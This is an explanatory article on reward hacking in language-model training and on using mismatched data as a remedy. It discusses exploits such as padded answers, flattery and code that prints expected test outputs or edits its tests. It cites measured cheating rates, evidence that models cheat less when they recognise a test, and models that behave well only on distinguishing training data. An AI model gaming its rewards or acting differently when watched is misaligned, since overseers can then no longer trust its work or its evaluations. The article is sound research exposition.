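# Using deliberately mismatched training data to reduce reward hacking

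## What reward hacking is and how training data can be mismatched

Reward hacking occurs when a machine learning model raises its score on an imperfect measure without doing what the measure is meant to track. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known case in which a boat in a racing game spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. In language models, reward hacking includes padded answers, flattery, and code that passes its tests without solving the problem. Most remedies try to improve the measure or limit how strongly training optimizes for it. A smaller group changes the training data, deliberately using examples that differ in some way from ordinary ones. Researchers mean several things by "differ", and distinguishing them requires a short account of how training works.

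### From human comparisons to a proxy reward

Given a prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer $y$. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, and training changes it by trial and error. The policy produces answers to a batch of prompts, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, and an update makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. These steps then repeat with the updated policy.

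The scores have to come from somewhere. Nobody has a formula for a good answer to "How long should I boil an egg?", so developers start from human comparisons, in a procedure that Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) set out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each prompt and answer a score $r(x,y)$ such that the gap between two scores predicts the annotators' choice:

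$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If one answer scores one point higher than another, the predicted chance that annotators prefer it is 73%. If it scores two points higher, the chance is 88%. Adding five points to every score changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the gaps between scores.

Training maximises a proxy reward, here the reward model's score. The true reward is what the designers want. They cannot compute it during training (otherwise they would train on it), so experiments estimate it with an answer key, a stronger judge or human votes. Other kinds of proxy can also differ from the true reward. A program that checks only the final answer to a maths problem gives full reward to a lucky guess, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.

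Suppose that annotators tended to prefer the longer of two answers about eggs because the longer ones mentioned egg size and altitude. Length is easy for a network to detect and predicts the preferred answer fairly well, so the reward model learns to reward length itself. This reduces its accuracy on the annotators' pairs only slightly. Wang and colleagues classify such long-windedness as a hack that exploits surface features, which they consider the most common type.

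The damage appears when the policy trains against these scores. The figures below are invented, but real averages follow the same arithmetic. The policy has three possible answers: 40 words giving the right time, 120 words that add the useful details, and 600 words of repetition. The proxy reward for these answers is 1, 2 and 3 points, and the true reward is 1, 2 and 0.

| Stage of training | 40 words | 120 words | 600 words | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
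|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 29% | 1% | 1.31 | 1.28 |
| Middle | 45% | 50% | 5% | 1.60 | 1.45 |
| Late | 0% | 16% | 84% | 2.84 | 0.32 |

At first both averages rise, since the policy mostly moves from terse answers to helpful ones. Later the proxy reward keeps climbing while the true reward loses three quarters of its starting value. This rise and fall in the true reward is called overoptimization, and Leo Gao and colleagues have measured the pattern in language models. The fall can be abrupt. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the true reward collapsed suddenly while the proxy kept improving. Wang and colleagues attribute overoptimization to hard optimization pushing the policy towards answers that were rare in the reward model's training data. Annotators saw few 600-word answers about eggs, so the reward model had little data showing that extra length stops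 helping.

### Why a better proxy is not enough

One might hope to write a proxy that no policy can exploit. Skalse and colleagues showed how demanding that is. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that the two functions rank in opposite order:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J$ is a policy's expected total reward. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy pays only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone beats cleaning the other two rooms, and the owner disagrees. Paying for the attic and the bedroom removes the problem as long as the robot follows a fixed list of rooms.

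The improved proxy becomes hackable again if the robot can act randomly. A robot that cleans only the attic, on six days out of ten, scores 0.6 on this proxy, while one that always cleans just the kitchen scores 0. The owner values them at 0.6 and 1, so the robot with the higher proxy score is worth less to the owner. Skalse and colleagues proved that when all randomized policies are allowed, a pair of rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a policy can't learn anything from a constant reward. This result applies to language models because they are randomized policies.

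The definition is strict, though, because a proxy counts as hackable if switching between any two policies would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, even if training would never make that switch. In everyday usage, a gain in the proxy that leaves the true reward flat also counts as hacking. Which policies training reaches depends on where it starts, how long it runs and what data it uses, so some remedies may work without fixing the proxy.

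### How common reward hacking is in late 2026

On 6 December 2026, TechRadar published *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), which covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than others. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the AI security company Gray Swan's public record of safety tests. Its reward-hacking test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The margins of error are wide; the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

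Rates this low do not carry over to every test. On a different benchmark, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found cheating in about 10% of runs for Fable 5.2 and about 30% for Opus 5.5. On one task, adding a line that told Fable 5.2 the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its rate from 34% to 7%, so tests may understate the problem when a model recognises them as tests. Some behaviour counted as cheating may also be a reasonable reading of a vague instruction. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games of a test of its "ability", but in only 1 of 10 when the phrase was changed to "own reasoning". Still, Vaid (2026) reports in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that, in experiments with six frontier models, 33% of agents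 cheated in the first round after being told that work passing the visible tests is accepted. All these figures are for finished models, after whatever defences their developers applied. Anthropic's researchers wrote in *training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026) that the industry lacks a general solution.

### The standard defences

A reward model ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the scores, for instance by taking the mean or the lowest. An answer that exploits a fault in one model then gains less, unless the others share the fault.

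Early stopping ends training when a trusted measure, such as human votes on a sample of answers, stops improving. In the egg example, it would end training near the middle row, if someone can keep collecting the votes.

The KL penalty charges the policy for differing from a reference model, usually the starting point of training, so that training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

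averaged over prompts, where $\beta$ sets the price. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence measured on the policy's own answers (reverse KL); forward KL measures the same kind of distance on fixed data or on the reference model's answers.

### Four places where mismatch can enter

In the literature, training data can be mismatched in three ways. They can differ from the target distribution, the mix of prompts and good answers on which the designers want the model to do well. They can also differ from what the current policy produces. Data are on-policy if the current policy wrote the answers and off-policy if anything else did, whether a person, a stronger model or a much earlier version of the same policy. This distinction is slightly blurred in practice because proximal policy optimization, a common algorithm, can take several update steps on one batch of answers, and by the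 end the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote them. The algorithm therefore limits how much an update can gain from changing an answer's probability, which Liu and colleagues describe as clipping. Finally, an answer can be mismatched with the prompt it is paired with.

Developers can add mismatched data to the reward model's training pairs before the policy starts training. For example, a developer can pair a question about eggs with a polished 300-word answer about changing a tyre, and label that answer worse than a short one about eggs. Length and polish don't predict the winner of that pair, which encourages the reward model to learn whether an answer fits its question. The policy never trains on the tyre answer, which affects only the scores the reward model gives the policy's own answers.

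Developers can also introduce a mismatch through their choice of prompts. They train the policy on a subset of the available prompts, perhaps leaving out those on which they trust the proxy least. The policy still writes every answer, and each answer belongs to its prompt, but the mix of questions differs from the target. For example, a model meant to answer questions about cooking, law and medicine might train only on cooking.

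Developers can also add outside examples to the policy's training, such as solutions from people or another model. Ordinary reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the policy produces, so if the policy pads every answer, there are no short ones to reward. Outside examples can supply short answers. Such examples are called "off-policy" whether they are excellent answers to the questions users will ask or come from an unrelated task.

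Finally, developers can change the prompt attached to an answer. In recontextualization, the policy answers one prompt, and developers then train it as if it had answered another prompt that invites the misbehaviour more. For example, an answer written under "be concise" might enter training under "pad this as much as you like". In inoculation prompting, a similar method, the training prompt asks for or permits the unwanted behaviour, and developers remove that text when people use the model. The policy may well write its answers under the same permissive prompt it trains on, in which case the prompt and answer match and the mismatch is between training and use.

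| What developers change | Compared with the target distribution | Compared with the policy's current outputs | Compared with the paired prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's training pairs | Unlike: the answer is irrelevant | Can be similar in style | Unlike |
| Choice of prompts | Unlike in the mix of prompts | Same | Matches |
| Outside examples | Can be close or far | Unlike | Matches |
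| Prompt attached to an answer (recontextualization) | Unlike in the prompt | Same answer, but under a prompt that did not produce it | Unlike, sometimes only slightly |

"Off-distribution" data can be unlike the target or unlike the policy's current outputs, and the two are easy to confuse because people may not have said which distribution they mean. In the egg example, the policy writes 600-word answers late in training. A 120-word answer from a good cookbook is then exactly on target but very unlike the policy's outputs, while another 600-word answer from the policy is on-policy but far from the target. The tyre answer paired with the egg question could be far from both.

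In studies that report a benefit from off-policy data, the data are often like the cookbook answer. These results are useful, but they give little support to the bolder idea that data unlike the target protect against reward hacking. The cookbook answer might help simply because it is good and shows the policy what the designers wanted. Testing the bolder idea would require comparing outside examples that are equally unfamiliar to the policy but differ in how close they are to the target.

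## Mathematical arguments for and against mismatched data

A short formula combines the proxy reward, the reference model and the strength of the KL penalty to predict where training would end up if it ran to completion. One can use it to work out when cleaner data would stop an exploit and what drawbacks that protection would have.

### The optimum of KL-penalised training

Take a single prompt. Let $p(y)$ be the policy's probability of answer $y$, $\text{ref}(y)$ the reference model's probability, and $r(y)$ the proxy reward. The KL-penalised objective is then

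$$\sum_y p(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{\text{ref}(y)}.$$

To find the maximum, multiply each reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and divide by the total, $Z$, so that the results add up to one:

$$p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\text{ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \text{ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(y)}{\text{ref}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this for $r(y)$ in the objective leaves

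$$\beta\log Z \;-\; \beta\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p^*(y)}.$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence of $p$ from $p^*$, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore $p^*$, the reference distribution tilted towards high-scoring answers.

Suppose a coding model's reference version gives an ordinary solution 70% of the time, an excellent one 29.9% of the time, and an exploit, such as a program that just prints the expected test outputs, 0.1% of the time. The proxy rewards for these answers are 1, 2 and 5, and the true rewards are 1, 2 and −3, so the proxy is wrong only about the exploit. The average true reward starts at about 1.30.

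At $\beta = 1$, multiplying each share by $e^{r}$ gives weights of 1.90, 2.21 and 0.15. After dividing by their sum, the exploit has 3.5% of the probability, and the average true reward rises to 1.38. At $\beta = 0.5$, the weights are 5.17, 16.32 and 22.03. The exploit now has just over half the probability, and the average true reward falls to −0.65, while the average proxy reward doubles from 1.66 to 3.40. As $\beta$ decreases from a very high value, the average true reward peaks at about 1.41, near $\beta = 1.3$, and then falls sharply. This is overoptimization again, but it results from weakening the penalty instead of training for longer.

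The collapse is steep because of the odds between two answers,

$$\frac{p^*(y_1)}{p^*(y_2)} = \frac{\text{ref}(y_1)}{\text{ref}(y_2)}\;e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta},$$

which *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image-generating diffusion models, uses to explain reward hacking. The exploit scores three points more than the excellent solution, so training multiplies its odds by $e^{3/\beta}$. That is 20 at $\beta = 1$ and 403 at $\beta = 0.5$. The exploit started out 299 times rarer, so it overtakes the excellent solution once $\beta$ drops below about 0.53. (If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge overestimates are not vanishingly rare, a KL penalty can fail more completely than this.)

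*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that when the reference model gives every answer some probability, the optimal policy does too. The paper presents this as a benefit because it stops the policy from collapsing onto one answer, but it also means that no finite penalty completely removes an exploit present in the reference model.

### Anchoring the policy to cleaner data

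Suppose developers replace the reference model in the formula with a dataset of 70% ordinary solutions, 30% excellent ones and no exploits, but leave the faulty proxy unchanged. The exploit's weight is its share of the data multiplied by a large number, so it is now zero. At $\beta = 0.5$, the ordinary and excellent solutions have weights of 5.17 and 16.38. The policy therefore gives the excellent solution 76% of the time, and the average true reward is 1.76 instead of −0.65. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.25 raises the average further, to 1.96.

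These data are off-policy but close to the target distribution, like the cookbook answer about eggs. The formula gives no reason to expect the same protection from data far from the target.

The data also have to contain very few exploits. A filter that catches 99% of them would cut their share from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. The trained policy would then use the exploit about 1% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$, which may be tolerable, but 84% of the time at $\beta = 0.25$.

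The same protection can also block good solutions, because the policy cannot learn any answer that is missing from the data, whatever the value of $\beta$. If the rare answer were an ingenious solution with a true reward of 5, the average true reward would be 3.40 with the original reference model and $\beta = 0.5$, but still 1.76 with the filtered data. The filter affects the policy in the same way whether the rare answer is an exploit or a breakthrough, so developers gain from it only if they can tell which is which.

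Unlike the above, training the reward model on answers paired with the wrong prompts changes $r$ itself. The argument for this pairing is causal.

### Forward and reverse KL on the same example

There is a practical obstacle to using a dataset as the anchor. The penalty above is reverse KL, which requires the anchor's probability for every answer the policy writes, and a pile of examples does not supply such probabilities. Developers could fit a model to the examples, but a fitted language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost everything, and the exploit returns. The alternative is forward KL:

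$$\sum_y \text{ref}(y)\log\frac{\text{ref}(y)}{p(y)}.$$

Apart from a constant, the forward KL from the anchor to the policy equals the ordinary supervised training loss, which is the average of $-\log p(y)$ over examples drawn from the anchor. Computing this loss requires only those examples and the policy's probability for each. Lambert (2025) draws the same connection in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A method called DDRL comes with a theorem about anchoring reinforcement learning to data in this way.

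The optimum has a different form. Setting the derivative of the objective equal to a constant $\lambda$ for every answer gives $r(y) + \beta\,\text{ref}(y)/p(y) = \lambda$, and therefore

$$p(y) = \frac{\beta\,\text{ref}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)},$$

with $\lambda$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), which compares the optima under the two penalties, notes that $\lambda$ must exceed the highest reward. In the coding example at $\beta = 0.5$, $\lambda$ comes out a hair above 5, which makes the exploit's denominator tiny and its share enormous.

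| Penalty and anchor | Ordinary | Excellent | Exploit | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model before training | 70.0% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Reverse KL, reference model, β = 1 | 44.7% | 51.9% | 3.5% | 1.66 | 1.38 |
| Reverse KL, reference model, β = 0.5 | 11.9% | 37.5% | 50.6% | 3.40 | −0.65 |
| Reverse KL, clean data, β = 0.5 | 24.0% | 76.0% | 0% | 1.76 | 1.76 |
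| Forward KL, reference model, β = 0.5 | 8.7% | 5.0% | 86.3% | 4.50 | −2.40 |
| Forward KL, clean data, β = 0.5 | 8.8% | 5.0% | 86.2% | 4.50 | −2.40 |

Cleaning the data makes no difference in the last row, because forward KL penalizes the policy for neglecting answers that are in the data but not for adding answers that aren't. The policy keeps just enough probability on the good solutions to limit that penalty and puts the rest on the exploit. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves more generally that the top-scoring answer gets at least $1 - \beta(1-\text{ref})/\Delta$ of the probability, where ref is that answer's reference share and $\Delta$ is its lead over the runner-up. Here that bound is at least 83%, and making the exploit rarer in the reference model hardly changes it.

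The same $\beta$ constrains the policy by different amounts under the two penalties, so the table's comparison puts forward KL at a slight disadvantage. With clean data, a forward KL penalty would exclude the exploit once $\beta$ exceeded about 3.6, but the average true reward would then be about 1.36, barely higher than before training.

The formulas also describe the policy at the optimum, and real training often stops well before reaching it. Reinforcement learning can reward an exploit only after the policy has produced it, so a supervised term that keeps the policy near good solutions might keep it from finding the exploit before the run ends. If forward KL on clean data reduces reward hacking in practice, it presumably does so before training reaches the optimum, where it offers so little protection against hacking.

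Experiments comparing forward and reverse KL have had mixed results. In a maths test on a small Qwen model, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) got better results from reverse KL. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) got better results from forward KL, but its anchor was a modified copy of the current policy, which the model was not meant to imitate closely. Both papers compared task performance and did not measure hacking separately. *TD3 with Reverse KL Regularizer for Offline Reinforcement Learning from Mixed Datasets* (2022) is closer to the example above because it studied training from a fixed set of recorded actions. Policies trained with a forward KL penalty often chose actions that were absent from the data, and reverse KL helped to avoid them.

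### A supervised loss that follows from distrusting the reward model

A supervised loss looks better if the reward is not fixed in advance. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, started from the observation that human comparisons fit many different reward models, which disagree about answers that annotators rarely saw. They proposed choosing the policy that does best against the least favourable of these models:

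$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r}\;\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,a^1) - r(x,a^0) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big] + L_D(r)\Big\}.$$

Here $a^1$ is the policy's answer to prompt $x$, and $a^0$ comes from a baseline, such as the preferred answers in the dataset. The formula needs a baseline because comparisons reveal only differences between scores. $L_D(r)$ measures how badly reward model $r$ predicts the annotators' choices, and $\eta$ sets the balance between the two parts. One can picture an adversary who picks the reward model after seeing the policy. The adversary avoids lowering the score of an answer that won many comparisons, because that would raise $L_D$. But it can lower the score of an answer that nobody compared without raising $L_D$, so a policy that relies on such answers does poorly.

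This looks hard to compute, but it reduces to something simple. Under regularity conditions on the set of reward models, the maximum and the minimum can change places. For a fixed $r$, the best policy $\pi_r$ is then the tilted distribution, and its reward minus the KL penalty is $\beta\log Z$. The remaining reward term is $-r(x,a^0)$. Since $r = \beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$, the two copies of $\beta\log Z$ cancel, leaving $-\beta\log\pi_r(a^0 \mid x)$ and a constant. Making the same substitution in $L_D$ turns the whole problem into training the policy on

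$$\eta\beta\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi(a^0 \mid x)\big] \;+\; L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi).$$

The first term is the ordinary supervised loss on baseline answers. The second is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a policy on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Caution about the reward model thus takes the form of imitating answers that annotators liked, which are off-policy but close to the target.

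The paper illustrates the effect of the added term with three answers, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The dataset holds one comparison, in which a beat b. DPO's loss reaches its minimum whenever b has zero probability, so a policy that splits its answers evenly between a and c minimizes the loss. Adding $-\log\pi(a)$ rules that policy out, and all the probability goes to a.

The guarantee depends on how well the data cover the policy one hopes to match. Liu, Lu and colleagues define a coefficient $C$ by considering every reward model in the permitted set, and comparing its error on the hoped-for policy's answers with its error on the dataset's pairs. The worst such ratio is $C$. If a reward model could be right about the dataset and wrong about those answers, $C$ would be infinite and the guarantee empty. They also assume that the true reward belongs to the permitted set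 and that all rewards lie between 0 and $R$. With $N$ comparisons, the trained policy $\hat\pi$ then falls short of any covered policy $\pi$, in true reward, by at most

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{6}\,(1+e^{R})^2\,(C^2+1)\,\iota \;+\; 4\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]}{4\sqrt{N}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\iota$ grows slowly with the richness of the permitted set and with the confidence required. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound. Its absolute size is another matter. If rewards range up to 5, the factor $(1+e^R)^2$ is about 22,000, so the result is best read as a statement about what helps and how fast.

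A corollary covers another kind of mismatch, between the mix of prompts in training and the mix in use. If some type of prompt is ten times as common in use as in training, the bound becomes ten times as large. If developers left that type out of training, there is no bound. So this theory doesn't support training only on cooking questions when users will also ask about law.

Liu, Lu and colleagues tested the combined loss on two families of chat models with about 7 billion parameters. GPT-4, judging 150 held-out prompts per family, preferred answers from the models trained with it to answers from plain DPO 56% and 54% of the time. With so few prompts, the standard error is about four points, so neither result alone is clearly different from an even split. Scores also rose on two public benchmarks, and on one of these the gains were from 21.2% to 23.3% for one family and from 15.4% to 15.5%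 for the other. The researchers also report, as evidence of reduced overoptimization, that the preferred answers kept more of their probability during training. But the supervised loss directly raises that probability whether or not the model hacks less.

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, found a failure that the added loss doesn't prevent. An answer that is one point better than its rival still loses 27% of comparisons, so a good answer that appears only a few times in the data can look bad by luck. They constructed a case with three possible answers in which the starting model was already the best available policy. However large the dataset, training had at least a 10% chance of lowering the model's true reward by more than 0.1 points. This happened with DPO and several variants, including DPO with the supervised loss, because imitating the preferred answers doesn't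 help when a good answer looks bad in the data. The result is consistent with the guarantee, which applies only to matching policies that the data cover well.

A later test on reasoning problems found no clear benefit either. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested a closely related method that also adds a supervised loss to DPO. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method averaged 45.3% accuracy across seven maths benchmarks, compared with 47.9% for plain DPO. On two other models, the methods were within 0.2 points of each other. These accuracy results are little evidence about reward hacking, but they suggest that adding the loss does not reliably improve accuracy.

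### Minimax regret and rare situations

The coverage condition concerns answers, but there is a related result about situations from work on goal misgeneralization, in which a policy learns a goal that happened to fit its training and pursues it competently elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mouse in a maze. The mouse is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which during training is nearly always in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" works almost as well as "go to the cheese".

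Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a maze distinguishing if a policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly can still score badly on the right one. Suppose that 1% of training mazes are distinguishing, and that a corner-seeking mouse scores 0 in these and 1 in all the others. Its average score is 0.99, which is within 0.01 of the best possible. The researchers proved more generally that a policy pursuing the wrong goal can count as a solution if the share of distinguishing situations is no larger than the margin by which training may miss the optimum. Such a policy can then fail badly once distinguishing situations become common.

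Their remedy is to train against the hardest mix of situations instead of a fixed mix. Regret is the difference between the best achievable reward in a situation and what the policy gets, and the minimax objective is

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\Lambda}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\Big[\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ is a situation, $\Lambda$ a mix of situations, and $V$ the expected reward. The proof that this works is short. Because the policy can see which maze it is in, some policy is optimal in all of them and has no regret anywhere. Training that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum therefore has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on the worst mix, and so on any mix it meets later.

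They tested this in three simple grid worlds, varying the share of distinguishing mazes from 0.001% to 10%. In two of the worlds, agents trained the ordinary way on a fixed mix learned the wrong goal until distinguishing mazes made up about 10%. In the third, 1% was enough for agents to learn the right goal. Methods that search for high-regret mazes and replay them did better in most cases. With all of these methods, agents learned the right goal at 1% in the corner-cheese world, and with the strongest, they learned it in every world at every nonzero share tested.

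That strongest version computed the best achievable reward exactly, with an algorithm that solves each maze. No comparable algorithm exists for most of the work people give language models. A more realistic version estimated the best achievable reward as the highest reward seen so far. In the most complex world, where the mouse must collect keys to open chests, one such method did worse than ordinary training. High rewards in the distinguishing mazes were hard to reach by chance, so the estimate was too low and the method overlooked the mazes most needed for training.

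A more serious limitation for reward hacking is that in these experiments the reward is correct and the learned goal is wrong, whereas in reward hacking the reward itself is wrong. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the distinguishing situations, and they acknowledge that real reward functions may go wrong in these corner cases. For example, a model might be able to edit the tests in a coding task. If the scoring procedure catches the edit, adding many such tasks would teach the model to solve problems honestly. If it misses the edit, the same tasks would train the exploit. The theorem therefore supports adding distinguishing prompts only where the score is trustworthy.

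### Good behaviour only on the added data

The formula for the optimum applies to each prompt separately, so clean examples for one prompt do not change the best policy for another, where the faulty proxy still gives 5 points for the exploit. If added data from one kind of task protect the model on another, it is because the same network handles both and behavior learned on the first carries over to the second. The main objection to mismatched data is that this transfer might not happen.

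Suppose honest work earns 2 points on every task. An exploit earns 5 points on the target tasks but 0 on a set of added tasks, which have a reliable scorer. If added tasks make up 80% of training, a policy that always hacks averages 1 point and an honest policy averages 2. But a policy that is honest on the added tasks and hacks on the target tasks averages 2.6. This policy outscores the honest one as long as any target tasks remain in training with their faulty score, however many reliable tasks developers add.

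Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analysed how training would choose between such policies. They treat a model as a weighted mixture of fixed policies,

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y \mid x), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}},$$

where training adjusts only the numbers $\eta_i$. Gradient ascent changes each one at the rate $w_i(r_i - \bar r)$, where $r_i$ is that policy's average reward on the training tasks and $\bar r$ is the average for the whole mixture. They proved that every policy below the maximum reward eventually loses all its weight. When several policies tie for the maximum, the one that starts with the most weight pulls further ahead. How a policy behaves outside the training tasks plays no part in any of this.

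The simplest experiment used a deliberate mixture of two characters. Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, was fine-tuned on 1,500 transcripts in which Alice answered multiple-choice questions labelled "Distribution: A" correctly and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. The questions were identical apart from the label. The fine-tuned model answered as each character about half the time. It was then trained by reinforcement learning on A questions alone, with correct answers rewarded. Accuracy on A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, and accuracy on B fell from 0.40 to zero because the model now always answered as Alice. Training on B questions instead had the opposite effect. The pattern held for three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and for two real question sets in place of the artificial labels.

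A larger version had six labels and 20 characters, each of whom answered questions with three of the labels. Training on A, D and F selected the one character who answered all three. Accuracy rose to about 60% on those labels and fell to zero on B, C and E. In another version, the labels were years. Training on 2025 questions made the model mostly adopt a character who answered questions up to 2025, and further training on 2026 questions shifted it to one who stopped at 2026. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout. Keeping the training data up to date did not help, because the model could always distinguish new questions from old ones.

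These experiments show that the failure is possible, but not how often it arises. Barzdukas and colleagues planted the conditional characters themselves and describe the setup as artificial. Their reward was also correct, and the failure was refusal, not hacking. A model that has never separated added tasks from target tasks may have no conditional policy for training to select. The growth rate also contains the factor $w_i$, so a conditional policy that starts out very rare grows slowly, and a short run could end before the policy becomes common enough to matter. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements might show whether this selection happens in ordinary training.

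The possibility is worth taking seriously. Frontier models already distinguish between settings. For example, Fable 5.2 cheated less when a line in the prompt identified the environment as a benchmark. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues from incentives that an agent able to tell alignment training from task training can learn to follow safety rules only during alignment training. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data with clean examples can strengthen the effect of the poison. In one of its experiments, the poisoned examples showed reward hacking under one system prompt and the clean examples showed normal answers under another, which gave the model an easy way to separate the two.

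Developers can try to remove the cues, for instance by keeping dates out of task prompts, as Barzdukas and colleagues suggest. This is harder when the added data are deliberately unlike the target tasks, because the difference that is supposed to help is itself a cue. Good answers to real users' questions give a model few cues, but it would easily recognise a separate set of honesty exercises with its own format and subject matter.

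## Reward models trained on answers paired with the wrong prompts

In *RRM* (short for "robust reward model"), Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, trained reward models on more than a million pairs that included answers to the wrong prompt. For example, a question about eggs might appear with an answer about changing a tyre. The mismatch is between an answer and its prompt, and it affects only the reward model's training.

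Some evidence suggests that ordinary reward models make little use of the prompt. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that reward models ranked candidate solutions in much the same order after the researchers deleted the question. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter reward model on pairs of long versions of the same answer, one on topic and one that drifted from the question. The model scored the on-topic version higher 50.0% of the time, no better than chance.

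### The labelling rules

The method needs no new human labels. The researchers shuffle the dataset so that each prompt also receives answers written for other prompts, and they label the resulting pairs by three rules:

- If both answers belong to the prompt, the annotators' original choice stands.
- If only one belongs to the prompt, that one wins.
- If neither belongs to the prompt, the two tie.

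Suppose the dataset has only two prompts. For the egg question, annotators preferred a 120-word answer to a 40-word one. For a question about changing a tyre, they preferred a 300-word answer to a 100-word one. The rules then give these labels:

| Pair of answers | Winner under the egg question | Winner under the tyre question |
|---|---|---|
| Egg (120 words), egg (40 words) | Egg (120 words), the original label | Tie |
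| Tyre (300 words), tyre (100 words) | Tie | Tyre (300 words), the original label |
| Egg (120 words), tyre (300 words) | Egg | Tyre |
| Egg (120 words), tyre (100 words) | Egg | Tyre |
| Egg (40 words), tyre (300 words) | Egg | Tyre |
| Egg (40 words), tyre (100 words) | Egg | Tyre |

In the actual procedure, two shuffles give each prompt four answers written for other prompts, besides its own two. That makes 14 new pairs per prompt. Eight have one on-topic answer, and the other six have none and are labeled ties. Liu, Xiong and colleagues started with 700,000 human and AI comparisons, so the full set would have had almost 10 million new pairs, many of them too easy to teach the model anything. They ran an ordinary reward model on a random half and kept only the pairs where its predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2. The final training set had 2.4 million pairs, about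 3.4 times the original number.

### The causal argument

Liu, Xiong and colleagues divide the influences on an annotator's choice into two parts. The first, $S$, is how much better one answer meets the needs of the prompt than the other. The second, $A$, covers artefacts, meaning features of the two answers that do not depend on the prompt, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. A simplified version of their model is

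$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\beta_S S + \beta_A A),$$

and the designers want a reward model in which $\beta_A$ is zero.

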